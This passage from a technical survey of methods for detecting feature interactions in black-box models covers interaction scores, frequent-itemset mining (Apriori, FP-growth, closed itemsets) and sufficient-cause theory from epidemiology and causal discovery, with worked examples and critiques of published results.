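Inputs can interact in a model even if they are uncorrelated in the data, because interaction depends on how the model combines input values, not on which values occur together. For example, the inputs of the small XOR function are independent, but its output depends only on their interaction.

Separate effects are easy to mistake for an interaction when an analyst averages over observed values. Suppose x1 and x2 are exact copies, equal to 1 for half of all people, and the model outputs x1 + x2. The average output is 1. Among people with x1 = 1 it is 2, because x2 is also 1 for them, so each input appears to add 1. Adding both effects to the average gives 3, but the output at (1,1) is only 2. Functional ANOVA based on observed values therefore gives an interaction of −1, even though the model only adds its inputs. If the analyst sets x1 to 1 and draws x2 from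 the data independently, each input adds 0.5 and the interaction is 0. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same result for linear models with correlated, normally distributed inputs.

Setting values separately, however, means running the model on combinations that rarely or never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 in this example. A trained model may give strange outputs for such combinations.

Correlation between inputs can also lead a model to learn an interaction that is absent from the process that produced the data. If the outcome depends on the square of x1, and x2 is almost a copy of x1, a model that learns x1·x2 will predict nearly as well as one that learns x1². Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious, and discourage them by making their decision trees favour inputs already used higher up the same branch. But an explanation of an existing black box should report the interaction,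 because changing x2 does change x1's effect on the prediction.

Correlated inputs also do not always replace each other in a model. When Oh gave gradient boosting two nearly identical inputs, the model mostly relied on one of them, and the other had no relevant effect in 72% of the predictions.

### Methods from 2026

Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, proposes a simpler score. Write y for the prediction and y₋ᵢ for the prediction without input i. The interaction of i and j is then

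Iᵢⱼ = | |y₋ᵢⱼ − y| − |y₋ᵢ − y| − |y₋ⱼ − y| |

Because of the absolute values inside it, this score can be positive when there is no interaction. Without them, it would equal the size of the second difference. At the record (1,1), the two inputs of the additive function move the prediction by +0.25 and −0.25 from its average. If removing an input means averaging over it, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the score is |0 − 0.25 − 0.25| = 0.5. AND, which does contain an interaction, scores only 0.25 at the same record.

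Massi then divides the score by the total for all pairs that include i or j. Two inputs that interact only with each other therefore get the maximum score of 1, however weak their interaction is. Massi tested only the importance scores for single inputs, on three artificial data sets, and left the interaction score for later work.

Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, go further than measuring strength and classify the form of an interaction. SAILS cuts the range of one chosen input into intervals. For each record in an interval, it moves the input from one end of the interval to the other and measures how steeply the prediction changes. At any fixed value of the chosen input, differences in steepness between records can come only from interactions. SAILS fits an additive model to these slopes in each interval, with one curve for every other input, and compares the curves:

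- In a linear interaction, such as x1·exp(x3), the curve for x3 is the same in every interval of x1.
- In a product-separable interaction, such as x1²·x4, the curve keeps its shape but changes its scale.
- In a non-separable interaction, such as sin(π·x1·x6), the shape changes too.

Heiß and colleagues ran 30 simulations in each of four settings, with 1,000 records and nine inputs, and applied SAILS to the true function. Five inputs interacted with x1 and three had no effect on the outcome. When the inputs were independent and interacted only in pairs, SAILS made very few false detections and classified every interaction form correctly. Detection also remained reliable when inputs were correlated: SAILS did not falsely detect an interaction between x1 and an irrelevant input whose correlation with it was about 0.85. Classification was less reliable, because correlation disrupted the test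 for product-separable forms. Any three-way interaction also disrupted this test, even for inputs that were not part of the interaction.

They also explained a model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other inputs, and none of these interactions met the threshold for either of the two simpler forms. The model predicted higher use when radiation and temperature were both low, which would fit lighting and heating, and when both were high, which would fit cooling. These patterns are plausible, but nobody knows the true interactions in such data.

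SAILS adds little once an analyst has converted the data to items, because a pairwise interaction between two independent yes/no inputs can take only one form, Δ·(x1 − p1)·(x2 − p2), where p1 and p2 are the proportions of 1s. It is more useful before the conversion, for seeing what the cuts would discard. So far it handles only numerical predictions, and Heiß and colleagues leave classification for later.

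Oh asks what role an input plays in one prediction. The Shapley interaction index is −0.25 for OR at (1,1) and also for AND at (1,0), if all input pairs are equally common in the background. But in OR, x1 is unnecessary because x2 is already enough, whereas in AND, x1 is useless because x2 is missing. Oh separates these cases by running the model on four versions of the input: the record itself, the record with x1 replaced by a background value, a background record with x1 taken from the original, and the unchanged background record. Averaging over many background records gives the following:

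| | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x1 on its own | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Effect of x1 in context | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction (in context minus on its own) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the remaining inputs | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Label | Redundant | Gated |

Redundant and gated inputs both lose effect in context and differ only in the effect of the remaining inputs. An input is redundant if the others make up at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. An input is inactive if it has no relevant effect, standalone if its effect is about the same alone and in context, amplified if its effect is stronger in context, and reversed if its effect is in the opposite direction.

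On trained models where the correct label was known, Oh's method was right 86–88% of the time. Labels based only on the size and sign of interaction values were right about half the time and never separated redundant inputs from gated ones. Applying Oh's rules to Shapley interaction values worked just as well, with 88–91% accuracy in the better version. The improvement therefore comes from checking what the remaining inputs do, and an analyst who already computes Shapley interactions can add that check. Oh's measure was slightly less accurate than the Shapley interaction scores at finding the interacting pairs.

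Oh then looked at random forests trained on four real data sets. Among pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values, 45–57% had different labels. Oh compared only the 812 of 3,360 labels that stayed stable when the background data was resampled, and had no known correct labels to check them against. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own. Its interaction with body mass index added an average of $7,198 for smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted $8,804 for those below 30. The first figure comes from only seven people.

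Oh also tested the Adult census data, in a version with 81 columns. Interactions were active for only about 10% of the combinations of input and person, compared with 78–90% in California Housing. This doesn't show that the interactions were weak, since a low rate is expected when a table has a separate column for every category and most columns hardly matter for any one person. By another of Oh's measures, interactions made up 58–69% of the total effect in the census models. That figure is probably too high, because positive and negative separate effects cancel in the calculation but positive and negative interactions don't. Both results come from only ten people per model.

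## Defining combinations and screening them by frequency

The H-statistic and the Shapley interaction index score a set of inputs that somebody has already picked. An analyst who doesn't know which inputs a black box combines has to start from a list of candidates, and the list can be very long. There are C(m,j) ways to pick j inputs out of m. If the inputs are yes/no variables, each one picked can take two values, so the number of combinations of size j is

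C(m,j) · 2^j

| Size of combination | 14 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 200 |
| 2 | 364 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 2,912 | 1,293,600 |
| 4 | 16,016 | 62,739,600 |

The 14 inputs of the census extract give 3,304 combinations of up to three items, and a computer can easily count them all. With 100 inputs, there are about 62.7 million combinations of four items alone. Li and colleagues warn that their procedure may not run efficiently on data with hundreds of variables.

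They shorten the list by requiring each combination to be reasonably common. For k inputs and a list q with one value for each, the requirement is

P((X₁, …, Xₖ) = q) > σ

where σ is a minimum frequency that the analyst chooses.

### Support and why it can only fall

The support of an itemset is the share of records in which all its items hold. In Li and colleagues' definition, σ is the minimum support. (Their inequality is strict, whereas most mining programs also keep itemsets that exactly reach the threshold.)

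In the census extract, 16,192 of the 48,842 people are women, so {male = no} has a support of 33.2%. Adding a condition can only shrink this group or leave it unchanged, so the support of {male = no, self-employed = no, US = yes} is at most 33.2%. It is also at least 11.5%, because the extract contains only 5,557 self-employed people and 5,010 foreigners. Even if all of them were women and nobody were in both groups, 5,625 women would remain.

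Adding items to an itemset never raises its support. So if an itemset is too rare, every larger itemset that contains it is also too rare and doesn't need to be counted.

Suppose an analyst sets the minimum support for the census data at 20%, or 9,769 people. Eight of the 28 single items fall short: over 60, self-employed, government employer, no completed high school, not white, over 50 hours, under 30 hours, and not a US national. The other 20 items can form at most 184 pairs and 1,032 triples. One pass through the data therefore cuts the 3,304 candidates to at most 1,236, but it also removes every combination that picks out government employees or people who are not US nationals. The analyst should check what a threshold excludes before relying on it.

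### Apriori: one size at a time

Li and colleagues search for frequent itemsets with Apriori, an algorithm that Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, designed for shop records. Each record in such data lists what one customer bought. Their worked example has four sales of products numbered 1 to 5, and an itemset needs to appear in at least two sales:

| Sale | Products |
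|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| D | 2, 5 |

Apriori first counts single products, then builds pairs from the frequent products, then triples from the frequent pairs, and so on until no candidates remain.

| Pass | Candidates, with the number of sales | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}: 2, {2}: 3, {3}: 3, {4}: 1, {5}: 3 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {5} |
| 2 | {1,2}: 1, {1,3}: 2, {1,5}: 1, {2,3}: 2, {2,5}: 3, {3,5}: 2 | {1,3}, {2,3}, {2,5}, {3,5} |
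| 3 | {2,3,5}: 2 | {2,3,5} |

Apriori removes product 4 in the first pass, so it never appears in a pair. To build triples, the algorithm joins frequent pairs that differ only in their last product. Here only {2,3} and {2,5} do, and they give {2,3,5}. Before counting this triple, the algorithm checks that every pair inside it is frequent, including {3,5}, which was not used in the join. Altogether it counts 12 of the 31 possible itemsets for five products.

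The check on smaller itemsets matters more in larger problems. Agrawal and Srikant give an example in which the frequent triples are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}. Joining these triples produces {1,2,3,4} and {1,3,4,5}. Apriori discards {1,3,4,5} without counting it, because {1,4,5} is not frequent. Earlier algorithms built their candidates while reading each sale, so a single sale of all five products would have led them to count five four-product sets. In Agrawal and Srikant's experiments, Apriori was about three times faster than these algorithms on small problems and more than ten times faster on large ones.

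The same steps work on census items. If both values of an input are frequent, the second pass may test the impossible pair {male = yes, male = no}, but it drops the pair because no record contains both values.

### FP-growth: no list of candidates

Apriori reads the data once for each size of itemset, and its candidate lists can grow very large. With 10,000 frequent items, it has to count more than 10 million pairs. To find one frequent itemset of 100 items, it has to generate about 10^30 candidates. Han, Pei and Yin give these figures in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation* as the reason for their alternative, FP-growth, which reads the data only twice.

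On the four sales above, the first reading finds the frequent products 1, 2, 3 and 5. FP-growth ranks them from most to least common. Products 2, 3 and 5 are tied, so any order among them will do, and product 1 comes last. The second reading rewrites each sale in this order, leaving out product 4:

| Sale | Frequent products in order |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 1 |
| D | 2, 5 |

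FP-growth stores these lists as a tree. Each list is a path down from the root, and lists that start the same way share the first part of their path. Sales B and C share three steps, and sale D shares only the first of those. Each point on the tree records how many sales pass through it, so the algorithm no longer needs the original data.

FP-growth then works upwards from the rarest product. Two paths lead to product 1, one through 3 and the other through 2, 3 and 5. Across these two sales, product 3 appears twice and products 2 and 5 once each, so {1,3} is the only frequent combination with product 1. Product 5 appears in three sales. Product 2 comes before it in all three and product 3 in two, which gives {2,5}, {3,5} and {2,3,5}. Product 3 follows product 2 in two sales, which gives {2,3}. FP-growth gets the same result as Apriori by counting single products within smaller and smaller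 parts of the data, without listing pairs or triples to test.

The tree saves the most space when many records begin with the same items. In one data set of 67,557 records with 43 items each, the items that appeared in at least half the records occurred 2,219,609 times in total, but the tree needed only 13,449 nodes. Han and colleagues found FP-growth about ten times faster than Apriori. But a huge data set whose records have little in common produces a large tree, and Pei, Han and colleagues conclude in *H-Mine* that neither approach is best in all cases. Both return every frequent itemset with its exact support, so an analyst can choose between them on time and memory alone.

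### Closed itemsets

Many frequent itemsets hold in exactly the same records as other itemsets. An itemset is closed if adding any other item would lose at least one of its records. A search for closed itemsets therefore keeps only the longest itemset in each group that shares the same records.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, a method that builds rules from explanations of single predictions, illustrate this with six records over five items: bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd. At a threshold of 0.5, an itemset has to hold in at least three records. Nineteen itemsets do, but only seven of them are closed:

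| Closed itemset | Records | Other frequent itemsets with the same records |
|---|---|---|
| b | 6 | none |
| be | 5 | e |
| abe | 4 | a, ab, ae |
| bc | 4 | c |
| bd | 4 | d |
| bce | 3 | ce |
| abde | 3 | ad, de, abd, ade, bde |

For example, bde is not closed, because all three records that contain it also contain a, so adding a loses no records. The combination bce is closed, because only two of its three records contain a and only one contains d, so adding either would lose at least one record.

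The short list of closed itemsets keeps all the information in the long list of frequent itemsets, because the support of any frequent itemset is the highest count among the closed itemsets that contain it. For example, the closed itemsets that contain e are be, abe, bce and abde, and the highest of their counts is five, so the support of e is five.

The saving can be far larger than in this example. Pei, Han and Mao's *CLOSET* gives the example of a table with two records, one containing items 1 to 100 and the other items 1 to 50. If an itemset needs to appear in only one record to be frequent, there are about 10^30 frequent itemsets, but only the two records themselves are closed.

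Removing duplicate itemsets does not make explanations less accurate. Two itemsets that hold in the same records produce identical columns of 1s and 0s, so no calculation on those records can give them different effects. Li and colleagues use closed itemsets for this reason. They call a combination redundant if it is exactly as frequent as one of its components, and say that closed itemsets avoid such combinations.

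Among itemsets that hold in the same records, a search for closed itemsets keeps only the longest. In the six records, a and abe hold in the same four. By Li and colleagues' rule, abe is redundant and a should stay, but a search for closed itemsets returns abe and drops a. Somebody reading the explanation then has to check three conditions instead of one. Mining programs keep the longest itemset in each group because there is always exactly one, whereas there may be several shortest ones. For example, ad and de are equally short descriptions of the three records that abde covers. An analyst who wants brief explanations can still use closed itemsets to find the groups, and then look for a shorter member of each.

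Keeping only closed itemsets removes exact duplicates but leaves near-duplicates. If two census conditions coincide for every person but one, the shorter and the longer itemset can both be closed, although their columns are almost the same. Li and colleagues handle near-duplicates in a later step by requiring a combination to improve on the effect of its components by a minimum amount.

### Choices made before the search

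How an analyst prepares the items affects the result at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Cutting a number into ranges is the hardest part. Narrow ranges contain few records and may fall below the minimum support, while wide ranges mix cases that behave differently. Srikant and Agrawal, in *Mining Quantitative Association Rules in Large Relational Tables*, show both problems with a table of five people:

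| Cars owned | Married | Not married |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the five-person example, everyone without a car is unmarried, but this pattern covers only one person. Its support is 20%, below the 40% threshold, so it is too rare to keep. Merging "no car" with "one car" raises the support to 60% but weakens the pattern, because only two of those three people are unmarried.

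Srikant and Agrawal solve this by cutting the values into narrow ranges and also trying every run of neighbouring ranges as an item. Ten ranges then give 55 possible items, many of which overlap heavily, so the search takes longer and returns more near-duplicates. To limit this, they stop merging once a range exceeds a maximum support.

Srikant and Agrawal also measure how much information is lost when a numeric attribute is cut into ranges. Suppose ages 20–30 have a support of 5%, ages 20–40 have 6% and ages 20–50 have 8%. If the analyst drops the item for 20–30, the range 20–40 is a fairly close replacement, with 1.2 times the support, while 20–50 has 1.6 times. The analyst sets a limit on this ratio, such as 1.5. They show that putting an equal number of records in each range meets the limit with the fewest ranges.

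The simplest way to split a numeric input is at the median, as Li and colleagues do in their credit data for values such as the size and duration of a loan. Each half has a support of about 50%, so any one item passes a minimum support below that. But if the inputs are independent, two such items occur together in only about 25% of records, three in 12.5% and four in 6.25%. A minimum support of 10% would then rule out all combinations of four, however strongly they affected the model's output.

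Categorical inputs raise a similar problem when they have many values. A column for country may have more than 200, most of them rare. Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Data Mining Association Rules*, suggest merging the rare values into one item and dropping items that hold for nearly everyone. The census input "US" already merges all other nationalities into "no". Otherwise, each foreign nationality would be a separate item with a support of at most 10.3%, and usually much less.

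The analyst also has to decide whether absence counts as a condition. Counting only presence removes the factor 2^j from the number of candidates, so 100 words give 161,700 combinations of three instead of 1,293,600. Leaving absence out also helps with text because minimum support can't filter out combinations of absent words, which are among the most frequent in the data. If each word appears in 1% of documents, its absence has a support of 99%, and any three words are jointly absent from at least 97% of documents. A threshold high enough to remove these combinations would also remove the informative phrases.

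When several items come from one attribute, most of their combinations are useless. For example, nobody is both under 30 and over 60, and "under 30 and not over 60" means the same as "under 30". Li and colleagues do not combine items from the same attribute when they convert their credit and mushroom data. On the census inputs, this rule would reduce the number of combinations of up to three items from 3,304 to 2,720.

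The rule would also exclude a useful combination, "not under 30 and not over 60", which picks out the middle-aged. No single item in the recoded data does this. An analyst can apply the rule and still keep this group by adding "aged 30 to 60" as an item before the search.

The last choice is the maximum length. Li and colleagues say two to four items are typical for a readable explanation. Müller and colleagues object to fixed limits because short conditions can describe groups that are too broad. They prefer closed itemsets of any length.

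A length limit also interferes with the search for closed itemsets. If the limit is three items in the six-record example, the closed itemset abde is too long to report. If the program compares itemsets only with others within the limit, abd, ade and bde all count as closed, and the analyst gets three copies of the same column. If it compares them with itemsets of any length, none of the three is closed, and the group disappears from the results. An analyst who sets a limit needs to know which comparison the program makes.

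### What frequency establishes

The minimum frequency guarantees that a combination holds in at least a set number of records, which provide data for estimating its effect. This is a weaker guarantee than the "certain explanatory power" that Li and colleagues say it gives a combined variable.

The estimate's precision depends on the number of people who share the combination, not on the percentage. If n people share it, the standard error of the proportion predicted to have high incomes is at most 0.5/√n. One per cent of the census extract is 488 people, which gives a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points. One per cent of a table with 1,000 records is ten people, which gives a standard error of up to 16 points.

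Holding other inputs fixed makes the groups smaller. Four other yes/no inputs divide 488 people into as many as 16 groups of about 30 on average, and the error for a group of 30 can reach nine points. A combination can therefore be well above the minimum support and still leave too few people for a reliable estimate in the group relevant to a particular prediction. For this reason, Li and colleagues hold fixed only the variables most closely associated with the one they are studying.

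Estimating a combination's effect also requires records where the combination does not hold, and minimum support does not ensure there are enough of them. A combination present in 99% of records leaves only 1% for comparison, which is as much of a problem as a combination present in 1%. An upper limit on support would address this.

High support doesn't even show that the items are related. In the census extract, 89.7% of people are US nationals and 88.6% are not self-employed. If the two were independent, both would still be true of about 80% of people, and the pair would pass almost any support threshold.

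The pair's support also doesn't show that the model uses the two features. Support depends only on the input columns, so an analyst could calculate it before training the forest. It would be the same even if the forest ignored both nationality and self-employment.

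## Combined causes and how they are discovered in data

A frequent combination of values need not have any effect, so an analyst also has to decide when a combination counts as a cause. Philosophers and epidemiologists studied this question long before anyone tried to explain black boxes. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie starts with a house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place.

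### Causes with several parts

Mackie's answer is that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and that the rest of the set would not have started the fire without it. He calls this an inus condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. A is an inus condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that

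P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y holds

and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Here A is the short-circuit, X is "inflammable material and no sprinkler", and Y covers every other way a fire can start. The claim that the short-circuit caused this particular fire adds that A and X were both present, and that every sufficient set without the short-circuit was absent.

*Causes* (Rothman, 1976) gave epidemiologists a similar model. Each "sufficient cause" is a set of component causes, none of which can be left out, and the disease occurs whenever one of the sets is complete. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses this model to explain why smoking does not give everyone lung cancer. Smoking needs other components, such as a genetic susceptibility, to complete a set.

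Rothman and Greenland point out that, in this model, the strength of a component cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Suppose a fire starts only when a burning cigarette stub meets flammable material. In a building where 90% of rooms contain flammable material, dropping a stub in a random room raises the chance of fire by 90 percentage points. Where only 1% of rooms contain it, dropping a stub raises the chance by one point. A statistical test could easily miss the stub's effect in the second building, even though fires start the same way in both.

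### Showing that two factors act together

Different lists of sufficient causes can fit the same outcomes. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures*, give an example with three yes/no factors. The outcome occurs when exactly one of x2 and x3 is present, with or without x1, and also when all three factors are present. "x2 without x3" and "x3 without x2" cover the first four cases. Adding either "x1 with x2" or "x1 with x3" covers the last one. Both lists predict every outcome correctly, so no amount of data can show whether x1 works with x2 or with x3.

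VanderWeele and Richardson therefore say that two factors have a sufficient cause interaction only if every possible list of sufficient causes has one that contains both factors. This means at least one individual would have the outcome with both factors present, but not with either one alone.

Nobody can observe the same person with and without a factor, so epidemiologists have to infer this from risks in groups. Write p11 for the risk with both factors, and p10 and p01 for the risks with only the first or only the second. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived conditions that don't require each factor to work in the same direction for everyone. For two factors the condition is

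p11 − p10 − p01 > 0

If p11 exceeds p10 + p01, at least one person must need both factors to have the outcome. Otherwise, everyone who would have the outcome with both factors would also have it with at least one of them alone, so p11 couldn't exceed p10 + p01.

The condition is stricter than a positive second difference, which also adds p00, the risk with neither factor. In the earlier default example, with risks of 0.1 for neither factor, 0.2 for either one and 0.4 for both, the second difference is 0.1. But 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the stricter test is inconclusive. An analyst who knows that neither factor ever prevents a default can use the second difference instead, and conclude that at least 10% of these borrowers would default only if they had both factors. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (2024) gives this version of the test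 for treatments that never do harm.

Bladder cancer data from 215 patients and 191 controls, which VanderWeele and Richardson reprint, show how demanding the test is with three factors. The odds of cancer were 6.3 times as high for smokers with two particular gene variants as for non-smokers with neither. If odds ratios approximate risk ratios, as they do for a rare disease, passing the test requires this figure to exceed the sum of the odds ratios for people with exactly two of the three factors. That sum is 1.3 + 3.4 + 2.6 = 7.3, so the data do not establish that the three factors act together. They don't rule it out either, because factors can act together without passing the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.3 runs from 2.0 to 20.3.

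Group risks also cannot reveal the full list of sufficient causes. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (2017) explains that two yes/no factors give only four observable risks, but there are nine possible classes of sufficient cause.

Sufficient cause interactions are much easier to study in a black-box classifier, because an analyst can run it on the same record with each value switched on or off. Three runs can prove an interaction if the class is 1 with both values present and 0 when either one alone is switched off. Proving that no such interaction exists is harder, because the analyst must check every setting of the other inputs.

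### Single causes first, then pairs

Ma, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Combined Causes in Large Data Sets*, wanted to find joint causes without knowing in advance which factors to test. They define a combined cause as a combination that causes the outcome although none of its components does. In their example, a cigarette stub and inflammable material can start a fire together although neither may do so alone, whereas a sprinkler and rain each wet the ground by themselves. Mackie, by contrast, counts the short-circuit as a cause because it completes a sufficient set.

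Their method, Multi-level HITON-PC, works on yes/no columns and has four steps:

1. Find the single causes with HITON-PC, an existing algorithm. It takes the inputs associated with the outcome, strongest first, and drops an input if it is independent of the outcome given some set of inputs already on the list. At the end it tests the survivors against each other again.
2. Pair up the inputs that are left over. The new column for a pair is 1 where both inputs are 1.
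3. Drop redundant pairs. A pair is redundant if, among the records where one input is 1, the other makes no difference to the outcome.
4. Test the remaining pairs in the same way as the single inputs, against all the causes found so far.

For example, if education affects a model's prediction only through occupation, occupation enters the list first and education then drops out. In the fire example, the pair passes the third step if rooms with both inflammable material and a stub burn more often than rooms with either one alone.

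Setting aside the single causes leaves far fewer pairs to examine. Fourteen inputs form 91 pairs, but if six are single causes, the other eight form only 28. Ma and colleagues justify this step by assuming that the effect of any pair containing a known cause comes from that cause. The assumption also hides interactions between a known cause and another input. If a degree raises predicted income only among professionals, and the first step identifies the degree as a cause, the method reports "degree" and never examines the pair.

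The procedure could go on to triples and larger sets, but in their experiments Ma and colleagues tried only pairs.

### Causal rules from matched records

Li, Le and colleagues (2015), from the same group, start with pattern mining instead. In *From Observational Studies to Causal Rule Mining*, they search for frequent combinations associated with the outcome, then test each one on matched records.

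They show why matching is needed with a table of 430 workers. Men are more likely than women to have low salaries overall (61% against 52%), but less likely both among college graduates (20% against 27%) and among everyone else (64% against 71%). Men look worse off overall only because a much smaller share of them went to college.

To remove such distortions, the method pairs each record that has the combination with one that lacks it but has the same values for the other relevant inputs. It then calculates an odds ratio by dividing the number of pairs in which only the record with the combination has the outcome by the number in which only the record without it does. A combination becomes a causal rule if this ratio is high enough. In a small example with eight records, the method finds three matched pairs. In two of them, only the record with the combination has the outcome, and in the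 third neither record does. With the zero count replaced by 1, as in the experiments, the odds ratio is 2/1 = 2.

This removes most of the rules that ordinary rule mining finds. On a version of the Adult census data with 99 yes/no inputs, Li, Le and colleagues found 3,108 association rules, of which only 46 were causal.

Once a rule passes, the method discards all longer rules that contain it, on the principle that a real causal relationship holds under any conditions. For example, if college graduates earn high salaries, the method treats a separate rule about male graduates as unnecessary. This is correct if the effect is the same for everyone, but if it is twice as large for men, the short rule leaves out the interaction.

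### Tests with known answers

Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data sets of 2,000 records each. Precision is the share of reported combined causes that are among the known ones, and recall is the share of known ones that the method reports. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Data set | Known combined causes | Multi-level method | Causal-rule mining |
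|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inputs | 3 | 2 of 3 reported were known (precision 0.67) | 3 of 12 (0.25) |
| 15 inputs | 3 | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 3 of 13 (0.23) |
| 19 inputs | 4 | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 4 of 11 (0.36) |

Causal-rule mining found every known combined cause but also reported many extras. The multi-level method reported far fewer extras but missed one known cause, in the smallest set. One likely reason is that causal-rule mining matches records only on single inputs, while the multi-level method also tests pairs against other pairs, so it can discard a pair that merely overlaps with one that is a real cause.

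This comparison calls for caution. Both papers state that the list of known causes is incomplete, so some extras may be real. The number of combined rules also depends on the settings. Li, Le and colleagues tested causal-rule mining on what are probably the same three data sets, since the numbers of records and inputs and the class proportions match. With a different threshold, they got 6, 19 and 19 combined rules instead of 12, 13 and 11.

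The advantage also disappeared on larger data. On five sets of 5,000 records with 49 to 119 inputs, both methods found all the known combined causes, with an average precision of 0.84 for the multi-level method and 0.85 for causal-rule mining.

The way the researchers constructed the known causes matters even more. They took a true parent of the outcome, A, and split it into two new columns, A1 and A2. They required that A be 1 exactly when both halves are 1, and that neither half be a cause by itself. These two requirements are hard to satisfy together. Suppose A is 1 in 10% of records, and in each of the others a coin toss decides which half is 1. A1 is then 1 in 55% of records, and A is 1 in 18% of those (10/55). Where A1 is 0, A is never 1. A1 therefore still makes a difference to the outcome, 18% as large as the difference A makes.

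Weighting the coin changes the percentage but doesn't remove the association, unless one half becomes a column of 1s. To remove it completely, whoever splits the column has to look at the outcome. Otherwise the halves still have an effect, but the tests have too few records to detect it.

### No single cause and 18 combined ones

Real data have no list of correct answers, but the numbers of causes that Ma and colleagues found are informative. The table lists the smallest data set first.

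| Data set | Records | Single causes | Combined causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-votes (US Congress, 1984) | 435 | 0 | 18 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| CMC (contraceptive choice) | 1,473 | 2 | 0 |
| Sick (thyroid disease) | 2,800 | 3 | 8 |
| Hypothyroid | 3,163 | 3 | 4 |
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 3,196 | 7 | 12 |

Across the six data sets, the number of single causes never falls as the sets get larger, and the two smallest sets have the fewest single causes and the most combined ones. This is what one would expect if single causes are missed in small samples and then show up in pairs, but six data sets, two of them from the same thyroid collection, are too few to prove it.

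House-votes is the extreme case, with 16 votes as inputs and each House member's party as the outcome. Taken literally, the result means that no single vote has a direct link to party, while 18 of the 120 possible pairs of votes do.

The published steps can hardly produce an empty list. HITON-PC adds an input to its list if it is associated with the outcome, and removes it only if other inputs on the list make it irrelevant. The last input has no others to compare it with, so it stays. The list would therefore be empty only if none of the 16 votes was associated with party, which is very hard to believe. The program may have differed from the published steps. For instance, if it compared all the votes before removing any, votes that split the House in nearly the same way could have eliminated one another.

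Pairs could pass easily because the method tests a pair only against causes it has already found, and it had found no single causes. If one vote follows party lines, a pair containing that vote will also be associated with party, but no test compared the pair with the vote alone. The 18 combined causes are therefore much better evidence of how the tests behave than of how Congress voted.

Both examples of combined causes that Ma and colleagues give from the Sick thyroid data contain a low level of the hormone T3, so T3 too may well be a single cause that the first step missed. It may also not be a cause at all, because HITON-PC finds the direct effects of an outcome as well as its direct causes, and thyroid disease can itself change hormone levels. This second problem doesn't arise when the outcome is a classifier's prediction, because a prediction cannot change the inputs.

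### Can inputs that are not causes combine into one?

Suppose the first step has worked perfectly and found every parent of the outcome. The Markov condition, under which fixing the parents makes the other inputs irrelevant, then leaves no room for combined causes among those inputs. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, set out the standard definition, in which each variable is a function of its parents and some random noise:

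outcome = f(parents, noise)

The noise terms of different variables are independent. If the outcome has no effects among the inputs, its noise is independent of all of them. Once the parents are fixed, only the noise can change the outcome, and the other inputs contain no information about the noise. The same goes for any column g that an analyst computes from those other inputs, including a combined variable:

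P(outcome | parents, g) = P(outcome | parents)

This independence covers all the non-parents jointly, so they can't be uninformative individually but informative together. The two inputs of XOR do follow this pattern, since neither is informative alone but together they determine the output, and both are parents of that output.

A classifier that uses neither nationality nor marital status can't use the combination of the two.

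The cigarette stub is consistent with this because it is a parent of the fire. In a room with inflammable material, dropping the stub determines whether a fire starts. In VanderWeele and Robins's definition, every component of a sufficient cause is either a parent of the outcome or the absence of a parent. Ma and colleagues instead draw the fire with no arrow from the stub or the material, and support this with a textbook passage about two drugs, one of which has almost no effect without the other. But the criticism in that passage is that a graph cannot distinguish these drugs from two that work separately, not that the graph should leave out either drug.

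VanderWeele and Robins show how to add the missing information. They give the combination its own point on the graph, with arrows from its components and an arrow to the outcome:

stub → (stub and material) ← material

(stub and material) → fire

A combination of non-parents can still have an *indirect* effect. VanderWeele and Richardson describe a case in which x1 and x2 together produce x3, and x3 alone produces the outcome. x1 and x2 have a sufficient cause interaction if the data contain only those two variables, but not once x3 is included. Similarly, adding a column that records whether the material had ignited would remove the interaction between the stub and the inflammable material, because their combination makes no difference to the fire once that column is fixed.

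### How a parent gets missed

If combined causes can't consist of non-parents, they appear because the single-variable tests have missed a parent. The most ordinary reason is a lack of data. Suppose a model predicts high income for 70% of professionals with degrees and for 50% of everyone else, and an analyst has 360 records:

| Predicted high income | Professional | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 63 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
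| No degree | 45 of 90 | 45 of 90 |

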